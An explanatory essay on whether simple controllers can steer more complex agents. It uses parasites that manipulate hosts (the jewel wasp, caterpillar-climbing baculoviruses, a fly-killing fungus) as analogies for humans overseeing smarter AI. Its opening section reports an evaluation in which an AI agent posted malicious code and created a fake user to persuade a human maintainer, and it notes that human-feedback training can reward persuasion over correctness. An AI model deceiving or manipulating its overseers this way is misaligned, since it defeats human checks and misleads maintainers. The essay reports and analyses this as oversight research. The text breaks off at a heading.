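# Can simple controllers steer far more complex agents? Evidence from parasites that manipulate their hosts

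## What it means for a simple system to steer a complex one

Some parasites change the behaviour of animals far more complex than they are. Certain viruses make caterpillars climb before they die, hairworms send grasshoppers into water, and mice that carry the single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma* lose some of their aversion to the smell of cats. Biologists call this host manipulation. Natural cases of a simple system directing a complex one seem to be rare, so host manipulation is relevant to whether people could control artificial intelligence (AI) systems more intelligent than themselves.

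Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has called a baby's control of its mother "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He said this in a keynote at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal covered in *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

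His wording has varied. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) quotes him as saying that there is "not a good track record" of such control. In December 2024 he told BBC Radio 4, according to Common Dreams, that there were "very few examples", and that evolution "put a lot of work into allowing the baby to control the mother". Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he said "not many examples in nature" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Parasites might refute a claim worded with "only" but would hardly weaken one worded with "not many", and it is probably more useful to ask what their control consists of than to add them to a count.

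Hinton told reporters in August 2026 that he does not expect people to keep control of AI by "just outthinking" it (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*), so he wants developers to build something like a maternal instinct into it. Egan's earlier report, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, describes two people at the 2025 conference who disagreed with him. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who runs the startup World Labs, thought he was framing the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, head of the alignment company Softmax, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Neither offered another example of the weaker controlling the stronger.

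Bowkis (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, argues that Hinton is wrong because people already control nation states, which can do things that no individual can. One weakness of the comparison is that people of ordinary ability carry out each step of what a state does, and any of them can object, leak or resign. Some critics point instead to politicians and executives, who often employ people smarter than they are and still make the decisions. This is a fair argument against the idea that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Orangutans, for example, are clever but show little of the drive for rank that baboons and wolves have. But the gap in intelligence between a minister and an adviser is small, and pay, law and ordinary human feeling help to keep the adviser in line.

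In these cases, the interests of the controller and the controlled also largely overlap. A baby carries half its mother's genes, so natural selection favours mothers who respond to crying. Parasites, by contrast, control hosts whose interests conflict with their own. A host usually gains nothing from the manipulated behaviour and often dies from it.

AI developers expect to face this problem because they are trying to build systems that surpass people at most intellectual work, while much of the training still depends on human judgement. One standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The ratings help only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Once a model writes code or arguments that its raters cannot check, the same training rewards whatever persuades them. In Field's report, Hinton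 compares the situation to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. The same report describes a 2026 safety evaluation in which an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's model, posted malicious code on GitHub and then set up a fake user to convince the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. The episode shows that a human check can itself become a target, but not that the agent was cleverer than the maintainer. Weak-to-strong oversight means training, judging or correcting an AI system using people or models less capable than it is. Researchers already study it by having weaker models supervise stronger ones.

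### What "steer" can mean

Much of the disagreement over examples comes from the word "steer". When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks. The doctor has steered the patient in a thin sense, by causing one behaviour, and didn't need to know anything about the rest of the patient's mind to do it.

A thermostat does the harder job of holding a room's temperature near a target despite disturbances. When someone opens a window and the room cools, it turns on the heating until the temperature returns to the target. The thermostat is far simpler than the building or the weather, but it controls only one variable, and it has to measure that variable to control it.

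People want still more from advanced AI. They want an agent that pursues their goals in general and uses all its abilities to do so, including in situations nobody foresaw. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer explores how strange this becomes when the gap in ability is wide. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their own interests, assumes the alignment works as intended, and asks whether the ants would have got what they wanted. In one scenario, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, but they have never studied disease because no ant could have asked them to. When a disease arrives, the colonies collapse while the humans carry on with their tasks. In another, the humans are free to act as they like and find it deeply satisfying to kill an anteater near a colony, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the ants.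 In a third, the humans fully understand the disease but may take only actions that an ant could recognise, so they lead sick ants away from the nest and never develop a drug.

Conitzer finds no completely satisfactory arrangement. He argues from imagined cases and leaves aside whether anyone could achieve such alignment. Still, the bridge-builders are instructive here because the ants in that scenario have a set of useful single behaviours, which serves them well until conditions change.

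Parasites can clearly steer hosts in the knee-tap sense, sometimes triggering a short sequence of behaviours instead of one. Whether any parasite also works like a thermostat has to be tested. A parasite that keeps a host's hormone level high for days is regulating it only if the parasite adjusts its output when something disturbs that level. There is no good candidate for a host that takes on the parasite's goals in general. The nearest may be crabs infected with *Sacculina carcini*, a parasitic barnacle. The barnacle destroys a male crab's androgenic gland, which maintains male traits, and the crab then behaves like a female and tends the barnacle's eggs as if they were its own. This resembles Hinton's mother and baby, but the barnacle gets only brood care, a routine that crabs already had, and the crab does not work out new ways to help barnacles.

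### What "simpler" can mean

A controller can be simpler than the system it steers in several ways, and being simpler in one way does not always mean being simpler in the others. It may lack a nervous system, as viruses, bacteria, fungi and single-celled parasites do. It may have fewer parts, such as genes or neurons. Or it may be less able to plan, meaning to represent possible actions and choose among them by their likely results.

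*Toxoplasma* has no neurons, but it has many genes, roughly 8,000. The viruses that make caterpillars climb have a little over a hundred genes. A parasitic wasp that stings a cockroach has a brain with the same basic layout as the cockroach's, so the wasp is a doubtful example of a simple controller by any count of parts.

Hinton's claim is about intelligence, and especially the ability to plan. A virus cannot plan. Its behavior can look planned because, over a very large number of generations, the variants whose hosts happened to behave usefully left more copies. The virus inherits the result of this search but cannot repeat the search itself. Human supervisors, with some 86 billion neurons each, can plan very well, though perhaps less well than the systems they will have to supervise. So although the most striking thing about many parasites is that they have no brain, that is not what makes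 them comparable to people.

### Manipulation and the tests for it

In this field, a host is an animal that a parasite lives in or on, or uses to feed its young. *Behavior out of control*, an experimental study of resistance to manipulation, defines host manipulation as a parasite's alteration of the host's phenotype (its observable traits, including behaviour) that raises the parasite's fitness beyond what normal exploitation, such as feeding on the host's tissues, would bring. For example, a parasite that breeds in birds manipulates its host if it gets the host to sit where a bird will eat it. A change in behaviour counts as manipulation only if it evolved because it helps the parasite survive or spread. A change that results from illness, injury or an immune response, and that selection did not favour for its benefit to the parasite, is a by-product of infection.

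The theory behind this comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1982 gave the name extended phenotype to the effects of a gene that appear in an organism whose own cells lack that gene (Valentino and Greenspan, 2019, *Extended phenotype in evolutionary medicine*). *Extended phenotype of phytoplasmas in eukaryotic systems* lists both beaver dams and the manipulation of hosts as forms of it. Selection can act on a parasite's gene through the host's behaviour, much as it acts on a gene for claws through the claws. Suppose one version of a viral gene makes dying caterpillars stay high in a tree, and virus falling from there reaches more new caterpillars. That version will spread, and climbing is then part of the virus's phenotype. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, a meta-analysis of parasitic worms, calls manipulation a prime example of an extended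 phenotype and notes that it has evolved repeatedly in unrelated lineages.

A change in a host's behavior can benefit a parasite without being manipulation, or as *Zombies without puppeteers* puts it, "benefit is not mechanism". For example, mice with malaria stop fending off mosquitoes. This helps the malaria parasite, which needs a mosquito to carry it to the next animal, but the mice may simply be too ill to defend themselves. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* calls this kind of explanation the "boring by-product" hypothesis, and adds that a change could also be the host's own adaptation, or could benefit both host and parasite. The host's benefit can be indirect. An aphid with a wasp larva inside it will die, but its colony often consists of its own clones, and *A Parasitoid of Aphids Manipulates Host Mummification Site, With Effects on Survival* considers whether such an aphid might leave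 the colony to protect them. Researchers still dispute how many supposed manipulations are by-products.

The usual tests come from the parasitologist Robert Poulin, who thought that too many claims of adaptation rested on intuition.

- **Complexity.** Complex changes seldom arise by chance. General sluggishness scores badly here, while climbing, biting and holding on at a particular hour scores well.
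- **Fit to the parasite's needs.** The change should look designed for a purpose, and timing is a good check. A fluke called *Ornithodiplostomum ptychocheilus* lodges in the brains of fish and disrupts their vision and swimming, which ought to help birds catch them, and the fluke matures in birds. But the disruption comes before the larva is able to infect a bird, so it may well be plain damage.
- **Independent origins.** The case is stronger if similar changes have evolved in several lineages of hosts or parasites.
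- **A measured gain in transmission.** Researchers found that birds were about 30 times as likely to eat California killifish that carried a different brain-dwelling fluke, *Euhaplorchis californiensis*, as to eat uninfected ones.

*Wolbachia-Driven Memory Loss in a Parasitic Wasp Increases Superparasitism* restates these tests and ranks the gain to the parasite highest. It studies *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside tiny *Trichogramma* wasps. Infected females are more inclined to lay eggs in a host that already holds wasp eggs, which gives the bacterium a chance to pass from one wasp's young to another's. Because two species, *Trichogramma brassicae* and *Trichogramma dendrolimi*, show this tendency, the paper counts it as support under the test of independent origins. That seems generous, since the wasps are close relatives and the bacterium is the same.

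Some of the tests provide stronger evidence than others, but none settles a case alone. A very simple change can be an adaptation, and the malaria example shows that ordinary sickness can increase transmission. *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation* concludes that only experiments can separate cause from consequence. In the most convincing experiments, researchers delete a gene from the parasite to see whether the behaviour disappears, or put the suspected molecule into a healthy host to see whether the behaviour appears.

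### What a parasite can act on

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It passes them to other cells at junctions called synapses, mostly by releasing chemicals known as neurotransmitters. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that produces a particular movement or response.

Some of the chemicals that neurons release, called neuromodulators, change how readily whole groups of neurons respond. The ones that matter most for parasites are dopamine, serotonin and, in insects, octopamine. Fruit flies engineered to lack octopamine can still fly, but they are much worse at starting a flight and keeping it up. Their flight circuits still work but are harder to activate. Hormones act over longer distances. Glands or specialised neurons release them into the blood, and any cell with the right receptor responds, sometimes for hours or days.

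An insect's nervous system is a chain of ganglia, or clusters of neurons. Two are in the head. The brain, above the gullet, receives signals from the eyes and antennae. The subesophageal ganglion, below the gullet, controls the mouthparts and helps start and sustain walking. Ganglia in the thorax produce the rhythmic movements of the legs and wings. The neurons that prompt an insect to walk are therefore partly in different places from those that move its legs, so a parasite can interfere with one group and leave the other working.

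A parasite can steer its host without touching the host's neurons. The wasp *Cotesia congregata* lays its eggs in hornworm caterpillars, and its larvae grow in the body cavity, outside the nervous system. The caterpillar feeds normally until about eight hours before the larvae emerge, then feeds and moves much less. Octopamine in its blood rises sharply and stays high for days, apparently because the larvae slow its breakdown. The excess disrupts the timing of the neurons that drive swallowing. Injury probably contributes too, since the larvae leave holes in the skin and the caterpillar's response to wounds releases molecules that reduce movement. But the decline begins before the larvae break through the skin, so the wounds cannot account for all of it.

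## The jewel wasp: venom that removes a cockroach's drive to walk

The emerald jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, is a tropical insect that raises its young on live American cockroaches (*Periplaneta americana*). Most wasps that catch insects for their larvae paralyse them, but a cockroach is much larger than a jewel wasp, which could hardly carry a paralysed one to its nest. The jewel wasp instead stings the cockroach in the head. The cockroach can still walk but almost never starts to, and the wasp leads it away by an antenna.

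Libersat and Gal, in *Wasp Voodoo Rituals, Venom-Cocktails, and the Zombification of Cockroach Hosts*, consider this probably the only case of a wasp changing its host's behaviour in which the neural mechanism is well understood. Most of the evidence comes from Libersat's laboratory at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, so other groups have checked it less than the number of papers might suggest.

### The attack

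The wasp grabs the edge of the shield behind the cockroach's head and first stings it in the thorax, in the ganglion that drives the front legs. Compounds in the venom open chloride channels in the neurons there, which stops them from firing. The front legs go limp for a few minutes, so the cockroach cannot use them to protect its neck. The wasp then bends its abdomen around and pushes its stinger through the soft skin of the throat into the head.

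The stinger is about 2 millimetres long and may enter at various points, so it has to pass through different muscles, air tubes and parts of the internal skeleton on its way to the brain. Gal, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Sensory Arsenal on the Stinger of the Parasitoid Jewel Wasp*, worked out how the wasp recognises the brain. They removed the brains of cockroaches and replaced them with pellets of agarose, a jelly. Wasps stung a hard pellet for the normal length of time and left venom in it. When the researchers used a soft pellet or left the space empty, the head sting often took ten times as long or more. The sting was normal when they left the brain in place but blocked its electrical activity with a nerve poison. When they destroyed the sense organs near the tip of the stinger with liquid nitrogen, the average head sting increased from 1.2 minutes to 19.9.

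So the wasp seems to recognise a brain by how much it resists the stinger. This resistance is a proxy cue, a signal that normally accompanies the outcome the controller needs but can occur without it. Here it takes an experimenter to separate the two, by using a pellet of jelly that provides the resistance without a brain.

In earlier work with radioactive venom, about 80% of the venom ended up in the brain, mostly in and around a region called the central complex, and the other 20% in the subesophageal ganglion, according to Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023) in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior through downmodulation of brain central complex*. The wasp targets the ganglion as well as the brain. In *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion* (2010), Gal and Libersat removed the ganglion before the attack, and the head sting lasted 196 seconds on average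 instead of 39, as if the wasp were searching for it.

The wasp then goes to look for a burrow. For about half an hour, the cockroach stays near the spot and grooms itself almost constantly. When the wasp returns, it bites through both antennae, drinks the blood that seeps out, grips one stump and walks backwards to the burrow with the cockroach following. It glues an egg to one of the cockroach's legs and blocks the entrance with leaves and pebbles before departing.

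The larva hatches after two or three days. It feeds through a hole in the soft skin near the leg, and some days later moves inside and eats the organs. Haspel, Gefen and colleagues found in *Parasitoid wasp affects metabolism of cockroach host to favor food preservation* that the wasp takes about eight days to develop from egg to pupa, and that the stung cockroach's metabolism slows during this time, which makes the food last longer. If researchers remove the egg, the cockroach returns to normal within three to seven days. The venom's effects therefore last only about as long as the larva needs them.

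### Half an hour of grooming

The grooming is the better understood of the two effects. It includes all the movements of normal grooming, and it doesn't appear when the wasp stings only the thorax and a researcher pricks the cockroach's head ganglion by hand. The venom contains dopamine, and insects have two families of dopamine receptor, D1-like and D2-like.

In *Parasitoid wasp venom manipulates host innate behavior via subtype-specific dopamine receptor activation*, Nordio, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) injected the central complex of cockroaches with a drug that permanently disables both D1-like and D2-like dopamine receptors. When stung by a wasp six hours later, the cockroaches groomed far less than stung cockroaches usually do. Shielding the D1-like receptors from the drug beforehand restored the grooming, but shielding the D2-like receptors did not. A second drug, which activates D1-like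 receptors, made unstung cockroaches groom.

Knowing which receptor is involved doesn't tell us whether the grooming is manipulation or a by-product. Libersat and Gal suggest that it may keep the cockroach in one place while the wasp is away, or clean off fungi and parasites that could harm the egg. It may also be a side effect of venom whose main use is to stop the cockroach from walking. They consider the question hard to answer.

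### Days without walking

The central complex, a group of layered structures in the middle of the insect brain, takes in information from the eyes and antennae and helps to start and sustain walking. *On the Role of the Head Ganglia in Posture and Walking in Insects* (Emanuel, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) reviews the reasons for calling it a command centre, including that its activity rises and falls with the rate of stepping and that stimulating it electrically can set a cockroach walking. Descending neurons carry signals from the head to the circuits in the thorax that move the legs, and these circuits are much less likely to become active without a steady supply of those signals.

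Rana and colleagues put fine wires into the central complex of 21 cockroaches, injected wasp venom there and recorded 35 neurons for two hours. Average firing fell from 6.3 spikes a second to 2.9 in the first ten minutes. It then rebounded for about 20 minutes, roughly the period in which a stung cockroach grooms. After that it fell again and stayed low until the recording ended. Injections of salt water had no such effect. Neurons silenced with a local anaesthetic had recovered by 90 minutes, so the late decline was probably not just the exposed brain deteriorating.

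The paper is less clear about the size of that late decline. In a smaller set of nine neurons, recorded together with leg muscle, activity ended at about 60% of its starting level, but the discussion section gives a fall of about 70% for the main set. Activity was also lower downstream. Four to six hours after a wasp sting, descending neurons fired about a third less than in unstung cockroaches. The motor neuron used for posture and slow walking had lost up to 60% of its activity about 90 minutes after the injection.

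The researchers think GABA, an inhibitory transmitter in the venom, causes the first drop, dopamine causes the rebound, and other proteins and peptides cause the long decline. The order of events fits the idea that the central complex becomes less active and the legs lose their input as a result. But the evidence linking the central complex to the leg is a moderate correlation (0.56) from six animals, and Rana and colleagues say they cannot prove causality.

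In an older experiment that complicates the picture, Gal and Libersat injected venom into the subesophageal ganglion of unstung cockroaches. The animals then explored a new arena for an average of 0.1 minutes out of 30, compared with 7 minutes for controls. Venom injected into the brain did not reduce walking and may have increased it. Each group had only five animals. *Do Quiescence and Wasp Venom-Induced Lethargy Share Common Neuronal Mechanisms in Cockroaches?* (Emanuel and Libersat, 2017) reports that later injections of venom or anaesthetic aimed at the central complex did suppress walking.

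The volume of liquid may explain the difference. The 2010 experiment used about 100 nanolitres in the brain, while Emanuel and Libersat used 9 nanolitres of anaesthetic. The larger amount could have spread to the mushroom bodies, nearby structures that seem to restrain walking, and cancelled the effect. The wasp delivers venom to both ganglia, and both probably matter.

It is still unclear why the effect lasts for days (Borbor, Nordio and Libersat, 2025, *Behavioral recovery profiling of cockroaches stung by the venomous wasp Ampulex compressa*). Dopamine seems to be involved here too. In the experiments by Nordio and colleagues, cockroaches with disabled dopamine receptors still failed to run away two hours after a sting, but ran normally after one or two days instead of the usual five to seven. Octopamine, which makes insects readier to move (section one), may also play a role, because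 injecting a drug that mimics it into a stung cockroach's brain partly restores walking.

### What a stung cockroach can still do

A healthy cockroach runs when something touches it from behind. In Emanuel and Libersat's tests, unstung cockroaches ran at the first touch in all 42 trials. Stung cockroaches never ran at the first touch, and ran after repeated touches in only 3 of 29 trials. At the peak of the venom's effect, electric shocks to the feet had to be more than eight times the usual voltage to make a stung cockroach run. Once the shock was strong enough, the legs moved with normal coordination.

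In a stung cockroach, the signals that should trigger an escape still travel towards the brain. In *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom*, Rana, Emanuel and colleagues (2022) applied heat to the abdomen and found that neurons in the nerve cord carried the signal as strongly in stung cockroaches as in unstung ones. But when the abdomen was cut, unstung cockroaches ran for 11 seconds on average, while stung ones moved for 0.3 seconds. In the brain's central complex, the response to a harmful burst of laser light lasted about half as long after an injection of venom. This would help explain why the cockroach lets the wasp bite off its antennae and later lets the larva chew through its skin.

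A stung cockroach can still turn itself over when placed on its back, fly, and groom normally when sprayed with an irritant. It also walks when the wasp pulls on its antenna, which is the only kind of walking the wasp needs.

Rana and colleagues list swimming among the behaviours that remain unaffected, while Libersat and Gal describe it as dramatically shortened, but both rely on the same experiment, published in 2008. Researchers dropped cockroaches into water for a minute. Stung cockroaches started swimming readily and with normal coordination between the legs, but soon stopped and floated, occasionally moving their antennae. Because swimming and walking use much the same leg movements, this suggests that the venom acts on whatever sustains those movements, not on the circuits that produce them.

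The wasp may be exploiting a state that cockroaches already have. When both antennae touch the walls of a tight space, a cockroach often sinks down and stops moving, and rousing it then takes several touches. Emanuel and Libersat found that the postural motor neuron fired 18.2 times a second in alert cockroaches, 8.4 in resting ones and 2.3 in stung ones. They speculate that the venom evolved to act on the circuits that produce this natural rest.

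Gal and Libersat had earlier argued against a sleep-like state because stung cockroaches still move their antennae to explore and do not take up the typical resting posture. The 2017 recordings also showed a qualitative difference, because the motor neuron kept its regular rhythm in resting cockroaches but lost it in stung ones. If the idea of a sleep-like state is even partly right, the venom acts more simply than it appears to, by prolonging and deepening a state the cockroach enters every day.

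### Most failures come before the sting

A cockroach has a fair chance of avoiding the sting if it notices the wasp in time. Kenneth Catania, a neurobiologist at Vanderbilt University, filmed 55 attacks in slow motion in a small chamber. In 28 of them, the cockroach did not react quickly, and the wasp subdued it in about 11 seconds on average, according to Science News' *How roaches fight off wasps that turn their victims into zombies*. In the other 27, the cockroach fought back, and 17 of those cockroaches were still unstung after three minutes, which Catania counted as a success.

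*Meet the karate cockroach and other hard-kicking animals* (Langley, 2018) reports that the wasp failed against 63% of the adults that defended themselves, compared with 14% of those that did not. Together, the figures imply that it failed in about 21 of the 55 attacks. ScienceBlog reports that juveniles' defence almost always failed and that they were stung in the brain.

*How Not to Be Turned into a Zombie* (Catania, 2018) describes how cockroaches defend themselves. The cockroach first stands tall, which puts its neck out of reach, and kicks at the wasp's head with its spiny hind legs. If the wasp gets hold of it, the cockroach pushes the stinger away with its legs or holds the wasp off with a stiff foreleg, and some cockroaches bite the wasp's abdomen while it stings the brain. Fighting hard from the start worked best. The test was artificial, since it lasted three minutes in a closed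 chamber, and it could make the defence look more or less effective than it is in the wild. In the open, a cockroach might run away and a wasp might give up sooner, but a wasp that fails can also find a less alert cockroach.

These are countermeasures, traits that make a host harder to manipulate, and nearly all of them here work by keeping the venom out. Once the venom is in, the cockroach has little ability to resist. The 3 escapes in 29 trials are not directly comparable with the 21 failed attacks in 55, because the trials used a researcher's brush instead of a wasp, but the difference is large. A difference like this would be expected if the venom suppresses the behaviour a cockroach uses to escape.

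### The wasp and its venom

The wasp is hardly a simple controller. Its brain is much like the cockroach's, and it uses its senses throughout the attack. It feels for the head ganglia with its stinger, finds a burrow and then physically leads the cockroach there.

The simple controller here is the venom, a mixture of small molecules, peptides and proteins that does not detect what the cockroach does next. Engineers call this open-loop control, because the controller acts without measuring the system it controls. The wasp has to inject the right amount in the right place, because nothing corrects an error afterwards.

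Borbor and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by letting wasps sting the same cockroaches twice. A second sting six hours or a day after the first produced much less grooming, and even after a month, when the cockroaches had recovered, the response was still weaker than the first time. Yet these cockroaches groomed normally when given a drug that activates D1-like receptors, so the receptors were working again and something else about the recovered brain had changed. In the wild this would rarely matter to the wasp, since the larva normally kills the cockroach before it can recover.

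## A virus and a fungus that make insects climb before they die

Baculoviruses are far simpler than the jewel wasp. They have no cells, and their genome is a loop of DNA only 80,000 to 180,000 base pairs long, according to Clem and Passarelli (2013), in *Baculoviruses*. Most of them infect caterpillars. A caterpillar swallows the virus with a leaf, the virus multiplies in the gut and spreads to most other tissues, and after the caterpillar dies, viral enzymes liquefy its body. One milligram of tissue can yield more than ten million protein crystals containing virus particles.

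Many caterpillars infected with the virus climb to the top of the plant shortly before they die. The German name for this, *Wipfelkrankheit* (tree-top disease), dates to the nineteenth century. Biologists also call it summit disease, a term for any infected insect's movement to a raised position shortly before death. The height helps the virus spread because rain washes the remains onto the leaves below, where other caterpillars feed.

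### One gene, deleted and restored

A caterpillar must shed its skin to grow, and a hormone called 20-hydroxyecdysone triggers each moult. Nearly all baculoviruses of moths and butterflies carry a gene, *egt*, for an enzyme that inactivates this hormone by attaching a sugar to it. The infected caterpillar stops moulting and keeps eating, which gives the virus a larger body to multiply in. The gene's family tree suggests that the viruses acquired it from their hosts.

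*A Gene for an Extended Phenotype* (Hoover, Grove and colleagues, 2011) tested whether *egt* also causes climbing in gypsy moth caterpillars. Healthy caterpillars feed on leaves at night and spend the day in bark crevices or on the ground, hidden from birds. The researchers infected caterpillars with one of six versions of the virus: two natural strains, two with *egt* disrupted, and two with it restored. Each caterpillar lived in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a screen to climb.

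Caterpillars infected with the natural virus or a restored one died high up, while those infected with a virus whose *egt* gene was disrupted died low down. The restored viruses help rule out other damage from the engineering, which putting back one gene would not have repaired. This is one of the clearest cases of an extended phenotype (section one), since a single viral gene determines where an animal dies.

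It is less clear how the gene does this. All the infected caterpillars behaved alike until near the end of the infection, when those whose virus had a disrupted *egt* went back down to the bottom of the bottle. Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, point out that gypsy moth caterpillars normally go down the tree to moult. By blocking the moult, the virus may also keep them from going down. If so, *egt* stops the caterpillar from leaving a place it had already reached, rather than making it climb. Hoover and colleagues suggested another possibility, that caterpillars with little of the hormone are less ill late in the infection and can keep looking for leaves longer.

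One study suggests that climbing is not just a by-product of infection that any sick caterpillar would show. *Divergent Behavioral Phenotypes and Transcriptomic Reprogramming in Lymantria dispar Larvae* (2026) compared gypsy moth caterpillars infected with the virus, a bacterium or a fungus. Those with the virus climbed higher than healthy ones from 24 hours after infection until the last measurement at 72 hours. The bacterium caused only a slight increase in height at 72 hours, and the fungus a temporary one at 48 hours. The study tested only two infections besides the virus, so this evidence is limited.

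### The same behaviour without the gene

Han and colleagues repeated the deletion experiment in another caterpillar, the beet armyworm, with a virus that infects only that species. Again the caterpillars died low down when the virus lacked *egt* and high up when the researchers restored it. But here the gene seemed to work differently, by keeping the caterpillar alive long enough for something else to make it climb. Caterpillars with the natural virus began to climb about 52 hours after infection, and almost all those with the mutant virus were dead by then.

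Early death may not be the whole explanation. In a separate survival test at the same dose, caterpillars with the mutant virus lived 64.6 hours on average, compared with about 74 hours for those with the natural virus. At that rate, many of them would still have been alive at 52 hours, with time to start climbing.

Ros, van Houte and colleagues (2015), in *Baculovirus-induced tree-top disease*, used a virus that infects many species to test whether *egt* plays the same part in other baculoviruses. According to Han and colleagues' summary, beet armyworms and cabbage loopers infected with this virus died high up even when it lacked *egt*. So the same species of caterpillar needs the gene to climb when infected with one virus but not with another. Hikida and Katsuma (2021), in *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori*, report that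 deleting *egt* from the silkworm's virus doesn't change behaviour either.

Inactivating the moulting hormone doesn't seem to be enough to make insects climb. *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts* (Masoudi, Joseph and Keyhani, 2024) describes a fungus, *Metarhizium rileyi*, that inactivates the same hormone with a different enzyme and stops its hosts from moulting, but does not appear to make them climb. In the cotton bollworm, where suppressing *egt* does reduce climbing, infection also raises the level of juvenile hormone, which keeps an insect in its larval form. A third hormone may also be involved. *Baculoviruses manipulate host lipid metabolism via adipokinetic hormone signaling* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) links climbing to the hormone that releases an insect's fat reserves.

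### Wandering and light

A second viral gene, *ptp*, makes caterpillars wander. Gasque, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Baculovirus entry into the central nervous system of Spodoptera exigua caterpillars*, credit baculovirus research with discovering the first parasite gene responsible for a host's behaviour, which was *ptp*. Silkworms and beet armyworms infected with a virus that lacks *ptp* move around less, but the armyworms still die just as high up. Wandering and climbing therefore seem to have separate causes.

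Hikida and Katsuma recorded silkworms for 24 hours at three-second intervals. Healthy and infected silkworms switched between moving and resting about equally often, but the infected ones moved faster and for longer at a time, so they covered much more ground. The virus apparently increases the amount of movement without changing its basic rhythm, which is roughly the reverse of what the jewel wasp's venom does to a cockroach's walking.

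How *ptp* does this is unclear. The silkworm virus multiplies less in the brain without it, so one idea was that the protein helps the virus enter the brain. Gasque and colleagues tested this in beet armyworms with fluorescently labelled viruses. The virus appeared in the nervous system mainly from the third day, about when the hyperactivity starts. It seemed to enter through the breathing tubes and spread from the rear of the body towards the head, whether or not it had a working *ptp*. In silkworms, the protein increases movement even when its enzyme activity is disabled, but in beet armyworms it needs that activity.

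Light strongly affects the height at which infected caterpillars die. Bhattarai, Bhattarai and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Different Light Spectrum in Helicoverpa armigera Larvae*, kept cotton bollworms in columns 28 centimetres tall and let light in from only one direction. Infected caterpillars died higher than in darkness when white, blue or long-wave ultraviolet light came from above, and blue light had the strongest effect. They died lower than in darkness when the light came from below. The direction of the light made no difference to uninfected caterpillars. Han and colleagues describe earlier work on beet armyworms that had the same outcome.

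The virus thus seems to change how the caterpillar responds to light, and the caterpillar climbs because daylight comes from above. Light is a reliable proxy for height outdoors, but nothing in the infection appears to measure how high the caterpillar has climbed. When an experimenter moves the lamp, the infected caterpillar goes the wrong way and dies there.

### A fungus that kills flies at sunset

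The fungus *Entomophthora muscae*, which infects flies, has no neurons, but it isn't simple by other measures. *Signatures of transposon-mediated genome inflation, host specialization, and photoentrainment in Entomophthora muscae* (2024) reports a genome of 1.03 billion base pairs, several times the size of a fruit fly's. Much of the excess comes from stretches of DNA that copied themselves around the genome long ago, so the fungus doesn't necessarily have several times as many working genes.

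An infection begins when a spore lands on a fly and bores through its skin. The fungus grows in the blood and consumes the fly's fat first. After four or more days, usually around sunset, the fly climbs and extends its mouthparts, which stick to the surface. It then raises its wings and dies in that position. The fungus grows out through the skin of the abdomen and shoots spores into the air, and the raised wings leave their path clear.

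Naturalists have known about these flies since the 1850s but could do little to explain their behaviour, because the fungus is hard to grow and its usual hosts, such as houseflies, are poor subjects for genetics. *Robust manipulation of the behavior of Drosophila melanogaster by a fungal pathogen* (2018) introduced a strain that infects fruit flies in the laboratory. Geneticists have bred many fruit fly lines in which they can switch off a chosen gene or group of neurons, so researchers could now look for the genes and neurons that the behaviour depends on.

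In *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in ‘zombie’ Drosophila*, Elya, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2023) built trays that held 128 flies, each in its own narrow chamber 65 millimetres long. The trays sloped at 30 degrees, with food at the lower end of each chamber, and cameras tracked every fly for one to four days. Flies that later died of the infection stayed near the food and barely moved until about two and a half hours before death, when they began to walk much more. Their average speed peaked about an hour before they died, and their average height rose above that of flies that survived exposure to the fungus.

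### When up is no longer away from the food

A fly that starts at the bottom of a closed chamber can only go up, so these results are not enough to conclude that the fungus makes flies climb. Elya and colleagues therefore ran one test with the chambers laid flat and another with them sloped and the food at the top.

| Chamber | Average speed before the burst (mm/s) | Peak speed (mm/s) | Direction of movement |
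|---|---|---|---|
| Sloping, food at the bottom | 0.18 | 0.87 | Up |
| Flat | 0.19 | 0.80 | Away from the food |
| Sloping, food at the top | 0.15 | 0.66 | Down |

The burst of walking came at the same time in all three and was about equally strong. Only the direction differed, depending on where the fly had been sitting. When the food was at the top, the flies moved down in their last hours, the opposite of what should help the fungus. As with the caterpillars lit from below, nothing corrected the mistake. This is open-loop control. The fungus sets off the walking, and the fly's surroundings determine where it ends up. Outdoors, a weak fly often starts low, so extra walking will usually take it higher.

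The flies probably also have a slight preference for going up. In a longer chamber with food in the middle, they stayed centred on the food on average when the chamber lay flat, but ended up somewhat higher when it sloped. They walked equally far in both cases, so a difference in activity cannot explain the shift. A small plastic chamber may understate the preference. *Parasitism by Entomopathogenic Fungi and Insect Host Defense Strategies* (2025) reports that infected houseflies in wire cages climb to the top and die on the ceiling.

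Elya and colleagues also checked whether dying flies always speed up. Starving flies slowed down over their last five hours. Flies without water gradually became more active, but slowed again during the last three hours, when infected flies were speeding up. Infected flies that had no sugar during their final day showed no burst of activity, although they died at the usual time of day. The flies apparently need some energy left for the fungus to cause the burst, so the fungus can kill a fly even when it fails to control its behavior.

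### From clock neurons to a hormone

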